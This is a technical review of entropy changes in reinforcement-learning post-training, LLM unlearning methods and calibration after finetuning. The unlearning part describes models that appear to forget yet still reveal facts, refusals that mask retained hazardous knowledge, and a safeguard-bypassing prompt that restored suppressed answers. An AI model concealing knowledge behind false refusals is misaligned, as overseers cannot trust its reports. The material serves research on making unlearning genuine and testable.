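$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_j p_j(\log p_j + H)\,\Delta z_j = -\operatorname{Cov}_{p}(\log p,\ \Delta z)$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of $\log p$ is $-H$. The covariance is positive when likely answers gain more than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. In on-policy training, the average change in a logit is $\eta\, p_j A_j$, where $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, so

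$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{p}(\log p,\ p A)$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this law for language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Jin and colleagues also credit a separate analysis by Liu.

Under the law, whether entropy rises or falls depends on whether the model's likely answers are better than its unlikely ones, not on whether the update is positive (rewarding right answers) or negative (penalizing wrong ones). In the four-answer example with $\eta = 1$, the law predicts that entropy will fall by about 0.10 if only A is right and rise by about 0.06 if only B is right. Training narrows the distribution when the model's most likely answer is right and, at first, widens it when that answer is wrong.

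### Two tests of the law

Jin and colleagues compared the law with the entropy changes they measured while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They calculated the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and advantages in five training set-ups, including one-sided ones. Its rank correlations with the measured entropy changes were generally small. They suspect the optimizer explains the weak correlations, because the law's derivation assumes plain gradient descent and they trained with AdamW.

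Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found a much better fit in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with six reinforcement learning methods and compared successive checkpoints. The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases and explained 94% of the variation in the size of the change.

The two studies tested different parts of the argument:

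| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prediction uses | advantages | measured changes in the logits of the whole vocabulary |
| Period covered | one training step to the next | one checkpoint to the next |
| What must hold | the formula for entropy, and the assumption that advantages determine the logit changes | only the formula for entropy |
| Fit | weak | strong |

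Yu and colleagues measured the actual changes in the logits, including any effects of the optimizer, and then calculated the effect on entropy. Their result confirms the first formula above. Jin and colleagues had to predict the logit changes from the advantages, so their result casts doubt on the second formula. The first formula can be accurate even when the advantages are poor predictors of how the logits will change.

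AdamW and spillover through shared parameters are two possible reasons the correlations were weak. Clipping and repeated updates can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were also weak with one update per batch. Noise probably contributes too, since entropy changes very little in a single step and Jin and colleagues saw both quantities fluctuate. Changes between checkpoints are larger and easier to predict.

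An intervention by Jin and colleagues supports the second formula more than their correlations do. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method, which removes the updates on a small number of tokens with high covariance, left entropy at 0.209, compared with 0.018 under GRPO. Removing the same proportion of updates at random from tokens with positive advantages left it at only 0.058. High-covariance tokens therefore seem to cause much of the narrowing, even if the average covariance at each step predicts it poorly. Average mathematics accuracy was about 45% with both methods.

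Yu and colleagues ran each method only once and used a single family of models. Their measurements also require the logits after training, so the formula is more useful for explaining a change in entropy than for predicting one.

### Which answers lose the variety

Even a correct prediction of entropy doesn't settle whether a model has lost useful variety. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

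$$H = H(R) + P\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-P)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

$H(R)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. The other terms measure the variety among right answers and among wrong ones. Entropy can fall because a model makes fewer kinds of mistake, which is an improvement, or because it has lost some ways of solving a problem.

In all twelve final models, the average next-token entropy was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones can therefore lower a model's average token entropy without removing any correct method. The paper on clipping attributes the fall in entropy under true rewards to the suppression of wrong reasoning.

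Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by solution method. Every trained model they could assess had lost some variety in its methods. In a count that gives common methods more weight than rare ones, the models kept between 84% and almost 100% of the original number. Models that kept more tended to score higher at pass@64, but this is weak evidence because there were only five or six models of each size.

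Negative updates can also flatten the distribution by adding variety that doesn't help the model find a right answer. When Jin and colleagues repeated their one-sided training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy ended at 2.18 after negative-only training and 0.03 after positive-only training. The negative-only model still scored slightly lower on mathematics, with an average pass@64 of 57.0% against 58.8%.

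### Entropy eruptions in agent training

Entropy sometimes rises sharply when a model learns to act over many turns. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based world and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy repeatedly surged and subsided, whereas in training on mathematics it usually falls and stays low.

They divide each cycle into phases. In the first, the model quickly learns the required format for its actions, which concentrates probability on valid sequences and lowers entropy. The model's internal representations of right and wrong sequences are then very similar, so penalizing the wrong ones also lowers the probability of the right ones, as Razin and colleagues found in DPO.

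The covariance law explains why entropy rises at this point. The valid sequences are now the model's most likely ones, and they are losing probability, so the covariance between log-probability and its change is negative. As the distribution flattens, the model samples sequences that resemble each other less. Penalties then do less damage to the right sequences, which regain probability, and the distribution narrows again until the next surge.

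The extra variety in these surges was mostly harmful. Agents repeated sentences more often and chose product features that didn't appear on the webpage. Some of these faults persisted after entropy fell, and they accumulated over later cycles.

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a loss that separates right and wrong sequences in the model's internal representations. It stabilized training and raised Qwen2.5-7B's success by about 3 points on each task under GRPO. A Llama model that had collapsed to 0% reached 79.7% with the added loss. This is good evidence that similarity contributes to the surges, although changing the representations could also stabilize training in other ways.

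In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes both kinds of failure in successive versions of one search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. Raising the upper clipping limit in the fourth was not enough to fix the problem, and adding Clip-Cov in the fifth produced swings in entropy that gradually died down.

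## Unlearning: how an answer is pushed down and what takes its place

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually combine penalties with rewards, but unlearning often uses penalties alone, so the loss doesn't specify what should replace the forgotten text. Unlearning can therefore fail when the penalty damages the rest of the model or when the freed probability moves to another wording of the same fact.

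Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the model with one trained from scratch without the text to be removed. They call that text the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Retraining a large model costs too much, so they make this comparison only in small experiments.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Gradient ascent can lower the answer's log-probability without limit, and its push on the answer's logit, $\eta(1-p)$, is strongest once the model has already forgotten the text. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance falls quickly towards zero and its answers turn into gibberish.

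They observed this on TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers finetune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Forget quality is the score from a test of whether the unlearned model differs measurably from one retrained without those authors. A score above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. When the task was to forget 1%, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality after six steps and then got much worse. Forgetting too much lowers the score because a retrained model would still answer in normal sentences.

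A single step can work well in simple models. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that one gradient ascent step of the right size brings a linear classifier close to one retrained without the forgotten data. They prove a similar but weaker result for a network with one hidden layer. Both proofs require training examples that have almost nothing in common, whereas the records in a language model's training data share words and formats. The classifiers also have only two labels, so lowering one can only raise the other, and the proofs don't address which answer takes over when there are many alternatives.

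### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) in 2024 to slow gradient ascent down. They took the DPO loss, removed the preferred answer and rescaled what was left:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the current probability of the whole answer, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before unlearning. The loss has a floor of zero. Its derivative with respect to $\log p$ is

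$$w = \frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

so each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by $w$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

| $p/p_{\text{ref}}$ | $w$ with $\beta = 0.1$ | $w$ with $\beta = 0.5$ | $w$ with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |

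The last row is less extreme than it looks, because a 20-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely if the probability of each token falls from 0.95 to 0.30. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Like gradient ascent, NPO never stops lowering the answer's probability, but it slows down a great deal. Suppose a full-strength step lowers the answer's log-probability by one nat. After 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 10, 100 and 1,000 nats, and NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has lowered it by about 8, 29 and 53. Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast for logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples, where the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

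The TOFU experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with an added loss on the retain set did so while keeping most of the model's general performance. After the researchers tuned the weight of that loss, this combination also passed the threshold at 50% and 90%. The main comparison shows each method at the epoch with its best forget quality, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model. This probably inflates the results for gradient ascent more than for NPO, because NPO's scores leveled off instead of collapsing.

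NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. Weighted gradient ascent, a later method, gives each token its own. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $p_i^\alpha$ acts as a weight. With $\alpha = 1$, the updates are those of a loss on $p$ instead of $\log p$. Suppose an answer ends in "English", and this word has fallen from near certainty to a probability of 0.01 while the other words have hardly changed. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still penalizes "English" at 77% of full strength, but weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$ does so at only 1%.

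The finer control did not always help. When Li and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, weighted gradient ascent scored 0.52 at the 10% level on a combined measure of forgetting and general performance, while NPO scored 0.63.

### The same fact in other words

A slower penalty prevents collapse, but it does not determine which answer replaces the old one. One TOFU question asks which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After Li and colleagues applied NPO to a small Llama model, it replied: "She mainly writes in English." The standard scores nevertheless suggested that the model had forgotten:

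| Score (lower suggests more forgetting) | Before | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L, the word overlap with the original answer | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio, based on the probabilities of true and false versions | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. It can happen because the penalty applies to the whole sentence, most of which is not the secret. The original answer begins with the author's name. If "Hsiao" becomes an unlikely first word, the whole sentence becomes unlikely, and the model can start with "She" instead. After that new opening, the penalty affects the word "English" only through shared parameters. In another case, a model trained with NPO still gave the exact title of a book it was supposed to forget.

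To see whether such cases were typical, the researchers sampled answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and tracked each group's probability during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely group gained probability at first. Gradient ascent later damaged the model and the pattern disappeared, but it persisted under NPO. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the squeezing effect.

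A memorized answer is very likely, and penalizing a likely answer raises the probability of most other answers. This can explain the early gains without Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, which is strongest when the penalized answer is unlikely. The most likely restatements gain because the model has already learned the fact and training never penalized them. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, however, rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability, so a penalty does not always make restatements more likely.

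### Penalizing the model's own favorites

Li and colleagues propose to penalize the likely replacements too. They call this bootstrapping, because the model's own predictions supply additional text to forget. The token-level version, BS-T, replaces the single penalized token $y$ with a mixture

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda q$$

where $q$ is the model's distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The best settings in one test were $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. The sequence-level version, BS-S, samples whole answers that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set.

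The softmax formula suggests that BS-T changes less than this description implies. Lowering $\sum_j t_j \log p_j$ changes the logits by $\eta(p - t)$. If the ten most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, $q$ is almost equal to $p$, and the change becomes $(1-\lambda)\,\eta(p - e_y)$. This is ordinary gradient ascent at 80% strength, which still raises the logits of the alternatives. BS-T changes the direction of the update only at positions where substantial probability lies outside the top ten. BS-S can have a larger effect because it favors confident samples, so it penalizes the top answers more often than the model would normally produce them.

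The experiments also favor BS-S. The TOFU score in the table combines forgetting with general performance. MUSE tests the forgetting of real news articles and books. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Test | Original | Retrained | NPO | BS-T | BS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
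| TOFU, forget 10%, combined score (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| TOFU, forget 1%, combined score (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MUSE news, forgotten facts (lower means more forgetting) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| MUSE news, retained facts (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| WMDP biology accuracy (25% is chance) | 64% | – | 27% | 26% | 26% |
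| MMLU accuracy after WMDP unlearning | 58% | – | 44% | 52% | 54% |

The clearest gain over NPO is in general knowledge after WMDP unlearning. RMU, an older method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set, scored slightly higher on this, with 55% on MMLU, but it left biology accuracy at 29%. On TOFU at the 10% level, BS-S improved on NPO by only 0.01 to 0.03 across three model sizes.

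On the MUSE book data, both bootstrapping methods reduced the score for knowledge of the books to zero. Li and colleagues count this as complete forgetting, but the retrained model, which never saw the books, scored 0.30. Bootstrapping also cut the score for retained facts from 0.69 to 0.39. SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model, scored 0.30 on the forgotten facts and 0.60 on the retained ones. Li and colleagues describe its forgetting as far from complete, but its results were much closer to the retrained model's.

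It is also unclear how well bootstrapping prevents the restatements. The combined TOFU score does not measure whether a model's reply still contains the fact. Li and colleagues had another language model judge this and report better results for bootstrapping, but their instructions define the top similarity score as both success and identical meaning. In the example about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, BS-T wrote a fluent but made-up answer, that she writes in "the Taiwanese dialect". BS-S avoided "English" but produced a garbled sentence.

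### Training on a replacement answer

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning and found an effect they call a probability seesaw. When the original model had several plausible tokens, a penalty first moved the second most likely token to the top, and that token could still reveal the information being unlearned. Further penalties pushed that token down too, and the probability spread over random tokens. When the original model was nearly certain of one token, the probability spread straight to random tokens.

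Xu and colleagues' method, ReLearn, has no negative updates. Another language model rewrites each question in several ways and writes a vague but relevant answer to each version. For a question about how to contact a certain person, the new answer might be that fans can use conventional electronic channels. A further check rejects answers that contain private details. Xu and colleagues then finetune the model on the new answers, together with general questions and the retain set, and add a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

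They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on KnowUnDo, a set of invented private records. GPT-4o scored the fluency and relevance of the answers to forgotten questions from 1 to 5:

| Training | Forgotten | Retained | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 98% | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent, supervised retention loss | 100% | 6% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| NPO, supervised retention loss | 99% | 45% | 1.12 | 1.09 |
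| NPO, KL retention loss | 82% | 35% | 4.65 | 3.49 |
| ReLearn | 88% | 74% | 4.94 | 4.10 |

The original answer counts as forgotten if the new one lacks its key details or contradicts it, so a nonsensical answer scores almost perfectly on forgetting. Three volunteers scored ReLearn lower than NPO on forgetting (4.30 against 4.82) but much higher on relevance (4.72 against 1.22).

Small changes brought some of the suppressed information back. When the researchers switched the models to a less precise number format, the forgetting score fell by about 18% for NPO and 10% for gradient ascent, and rose slightly for ReLearn. A prompt designed to bypass the model's safeguards also lowered the scores for the two penalty methods but not for ReLearn. These results support replacing an answer over suppressing it. However, ReLearn also had far more varied training data, so a fairer test would give NPO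 the same rewritten questions.

### When restatements turn into nonsense

Models trained with NPO have responded in three different ways to questions they were meant to forget. Zhang and colleagues' models gave fluent answers with the wrong names and facts, Li and colleagues' models repeated the right facts in new words, and some of Xu and colleagues' models wrote nonsense.

Part of the explanation is how far the suppression goes. Li and colleagues saw restatements of the answer gain probability and then lose it within a single gradient ascent run, which matches the order Xu and colleagues describe. A fading weight can leave a model at the restatement stage for a long time, whereas a constant weight pushes it further. The starting distribution also matters, because a model may have no plausible second answer to fall back on.

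The retention loss can also change the result. In the KnowUnDo experiment, NPO produced nonsense with a supervised loss on the retain set and mostly fluent text with a KL loss. The fluent version also forgot less, so the KL loss may simply have kept the model closer to where it started.

Researchers disagree about the final stage. Xu and colleagues describe probability spreading over random tokens, but Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that models trained with gradient ascent or NPO had very low entropy, with most of their probability on a few odd tokens. The measurements differ, since Gu and colleagues looked at the first token of answers to multiple-choice questions. Some of Xu and colleagues' own results also suggest concentration. On KnowUnDo, gradient ascent produced repetitive answers with a perplexity of about 1.3, where 1 would mean completely predictable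 text.

Both observations could describe one process, in which penalties first remove the sensible alternatives and a rare token then takes over, as happened when a shared shift in the hidden embeddings made ranking models repeat "textt". Neither study tracked the probabilities closely enough to confirm this.

### Refusals that hide what a model knows

A model can learn to say "I don't know" in place of an answer without forgetting the answer. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, including one that finetuned the model to answer "I don't know". That model often refused open questions but still chose the right answer to many of the multiple-choice versions, so it had kept much of the knowledge.

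Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO had a different fault. They avoided the first four answer positions, which looked like admitting ignorance when the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The models chose that option very often, but they chose it almost as often after the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." When the option's position varied at random, NPO-trained models selected "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

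Gu and colleagues also asked each question a second time after a refusal. Their own method, ReVa, starts from a model whose knowledge another method has already scrambled. It then moves the model's internal activations on forgotten topics towards a pattern taken from 20 refused prompts:

| Method | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then finetuning on "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
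| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR (another scrambling method), then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa's refusals lasted better, but this does not show that the model recognizes its own ignorance. The scrambling step causes the forgetting, while ReVa trains the model to enter a refusing state on these topics whether or not it still knows the answers. Models with ReVa chose "I don't know" on fewer than 10% of multiple-choice questions, so their refusals did not carry over well to that format.

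Gu and colleagues count a fluent made-up answer as dishonest because a user cannot tell it from a real one. Zhang and colleagues treat similar answers as a good result because a retrained model would also answer in complete sentences without knowing the facts. Imitating a retrained model and admitting ignorance are therefore different goals. ReLearn's vague answers avoid made-up details, but they give the user no sign that anything is missing.

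### Getting away from a memorized answer

A penalty can also be too weak at the start, because the factor $1-p$ is tiny for a token the model is nearly certain of. NPO has the same problem because its weight begins at 1. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, Garber and Tirer (2026) found a related weakness in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right.

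Their starting point was an earlier method, MDU, which trains the model to match a frozen target. The target is what the original model predicts when it cannot see the question. MDU measures the mismatch with the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, a)$, where $q$ is the model's distribution and $a$ is the target. Garber and Tirer reversed the order. The two gradients for the logit of token $j$ are

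$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,a)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\!\left(\log\frac{q_j}{a_j} - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,a)\right), \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j} = q_j - a_j$$

When the model is almost certain of token $j$, the first gradient approaches zero, but the second approaches $1 - a_j$. The next table applies the softmax formulas to a target that gives the memorized token a probability of 0.01. It assumes that the model divides the remaining probability in the same proportions as the target. Each number is the downward push on the token's logit:

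| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Weighted gradient ascent, $\alpha = 1$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,a)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\Vert\,q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient ascent pushes the answer down weakly at first and at almost full strength at the end. Weighted gradient ascent reduces the push at the end, but still starts weakly. The method in the last column pushes in proportion to the distance from a chosen target, so it starts strongly and weakens as it nears the target, as unlearning requires.

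Garber and Tirer tested the two directions on TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA. Before unlearning, the model gave the original token a probability above 0.9 at 92% of the positions they examined. After nine epochs, this share was 36% with MDU's order and 8.5% with the reversed order. Both runs had leveled off by then, so more training would probably not have closed the gap, even though the two losses have the same ideal solution.

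The full method, EMDU, also hides the whole answer when it computes the target, because visible fragments can help the original model predict the rest. On LLaDA, EMDU lowered word overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.82 to 0.03, while overlap with the retained answers went from 0.81 to 0.80. With MDU, overlap was 0.11 for the forgotten answers and 0.47 for the retained ones.

EMDU usually achieves this by making the model return an empty answer. LLaDA did so for 72% of the forgotten questions, and a second model, Dream, for 99%. Both almost always answered other questions. The overlap stayed near zero when the researchers reworded the questions, but an empty answer automatically scores zero. The test therefore shows that the empty answers generalize to new wordings, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The experiments cover only masked diffusion models, though the gradient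 formulas apply to any softmax.

### What an unlearning objective needs

The penalty on the text to be forgotten should shrink as that text becomes unlikely. In principle, it is safer to reduce the penalty separately for each token than for the whole answer at once, because one word may become very unlikely long before the rest. The choice of $\beta$ also matters in NPO, since at 0.1 the penalty's weight is still 0.67 after the answer has become a thousand times less likely. Neither approach helps with tokens the model is nearly certain of, which require a loss that pulls towards a target.

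The objective should also specify what the model should say instead. For private records, a vague answer or an admission of ignorance is better than an invented detail that a user might believe. Developers need to train the replacement answer on many wordings of the question and mix in ordinary questions with their normal answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to prefer "I don't know" also gave that reply to commonsense questions. Similarly, when Garber and Tirer directly trained LLaDA to leave forgotten questions blank, its overlap on retained answers fell from 0.81 to 0.51. It remains unclear whether a penalty adds anything once the model has a good replacement answer, because ReLearn worked without a penalty.

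A retention loss limits the damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities, and it can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 in NPO, both general performance and forget quality rose. They suggest that the retention loss preserves normal sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. A weight of 5 lowered forget quality again.

How well a retention loss can protect the retain set depends on how closely that set is related to the forget set. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measure this relation with the dot product of the two sets' gradients, the same kind of quantity that governs whether good and bad answers fall together in DPO. They look for the small step that best protects the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set by a required amount. If this amount is a share $s$ of the largest increase a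 step of that length could produce, their threshold means that, to first order, harm to the retain set is unavoidable when the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds $\sqrt{1-s^2}$.

Harm becomes unavoidable above a cosine of 0.6 if $s$ is 0.8, but only above 0.995 if $s$ is 0.1, when the gradients point in almost the same direction. Demanding less forgetting per step leaves more room to protect the retain set. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers consider stopping when the threshold is crossed. Their result applies to a single small step, so it does not guarantee that a long run will be harmless.

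Tests should check whether the model can still produce the fact in any form, not just in the original wording. Developers can reword the question, ask it again after a refusal, turn it into a multiple-choice question with shuffled options, and change the number format. Comparing the results with those of a model retrained without the text, at least on a small scale, would also catch excessive forgetting. For example, a score of zero may be a sign of it if the retrained model scores 0.30.

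Developers should also sample many answers to each question. Li and colleagues' examples used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so shows only one answer. If a model reveals a private address in 5% of its samples, its greedy answer may look safe. But a user who asks ten times has a 40% chance of seeing the address, and a user who asks fifty times has a 92% chance.

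## Does a narrower distribution mean an overconfident model?

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model with most of its probability on one answer. This makes the model overconfident only if that answer is right less often than its probability implies, so a loss of entropy alone doesn't show overconfidence.

### Why a reward for correctness leads to certainty

Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, 60% of which have the answer A and 40% the answer B. If it gives A a probability of $p$, its expected accuracy is

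$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

Accuracy is highest when $p = 1$, meaning the model always answers A. A model that samples A 60% of the time is right on 52% of the questions, while a model that always answers A is right on 60%. Training for accuracy therefore moves the model's confidence in A from a calibrated 0.6 to 1.

Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones produce the same average update, so the sign of the updates doesn't affect this result. In both cases, A's advantage is $0.2(1-p)$, and A's logit keeps rising until the model is certain.

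Supervised finetuning on the same questions has a different optimum, since its average loss, $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, is lowest at $p = 0.6$. A loss like this, whose expected value is best at the true probability, is called proper. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to explain why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. If answers with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement.

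DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule for predicting preferences, but the model's probabilities of generating each answer are a different quantity. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta \times \text{margin}) = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then about 4.05. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, A ends up about 58 times as likely as B, which is about 98% of their combined probability.

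Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy alone must put all of a model's probability on one answer. That is one way to maximize the reward, but if several answers are right, any split among them earns the same reward. The model is overconfident when it is just as certain on questions where it cannot tell which answer is right, but certainty in a right answer isn't itself overconfidence.

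### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the rest have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.05.

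AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5. ECE can also improve without any change in confidence. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate, which falls as the model learns.

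A model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities or from a number it writes, such as "80%". Token probabilities can be multiplied or averaged, and the results differ. If an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, their product is 0.86 but their geometric mean is 0.95. When a model reasons before answering, it often settles on an answer before it writes the final line. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this inflates the probability of the final answer.

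Nakkiran and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling 50 answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

### Supervised finetuning and DPO

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is a well-known early source for the claim that finetuning harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

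Nakkiran and colleagues tested the pattern in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the finetuned ones were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version.

Pretrained models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer to an easy problem was almost always right, but many samples gave a different answer. Narrowing such a model's distribution would improve its calibration.

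Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for answers that were wrong despite a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. They asked 22,267 factual questions at each stage of training of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column below divides the confident wrong answers by all the confident answers:

| Stage | Confident wrong answers | Confident answers, share of all | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
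|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63 | 6.8% | 4% |
| Supervised finetuning | 258 | 14.4% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 852 | 28.5% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but much of that increase came from a fourfold rise in confident answers. The last column roughly tripled, which is better evidence of overconfidence. The values in that column are harder to interpret than the increase, because a three-token answer at the threshold has a total probability of only 0.86.

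In a comparison of five pretrained models with their released, finetuned versions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after finetuning in the paper's main table but rose in its breakdown by question set. ECE increased in both, so the direction of the calibration result is more reliable than its size.

Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format, a possibility that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving finetuned models plain questions without the chat markers:

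| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Finetuned, chat format | Finetuned, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase, but this is barely true of Mistral and untrue of the other two, where removing the chat format eliminated most of the extra errors. Even without that format, the models still made four to fourteen times as many errors as the pretrained models.

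### GRPO and confidence in wrong answers

GRPO can raise a model's confidence in both right and wrong answers. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and found that its confidence in both was close to 1 after 240 steps. They attribute this to the clipping of penalties, but that explanation is doubtful because clipping penalties raised entropy in the random-reward experiments described earlier.

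Ma and colleagues measured calibration before and after GRPO on Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
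| Before training | stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence error covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It could never be larger than ECE under the published formula, so Ma and colleagues presumably averaged it over only the answers in those bins.

ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence because accuracy rose by 11 points. The overconfidence error rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence, so whether GRPO made this model more overconfident depends on which kind of confidence you measure. AUC fell for both, and after training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

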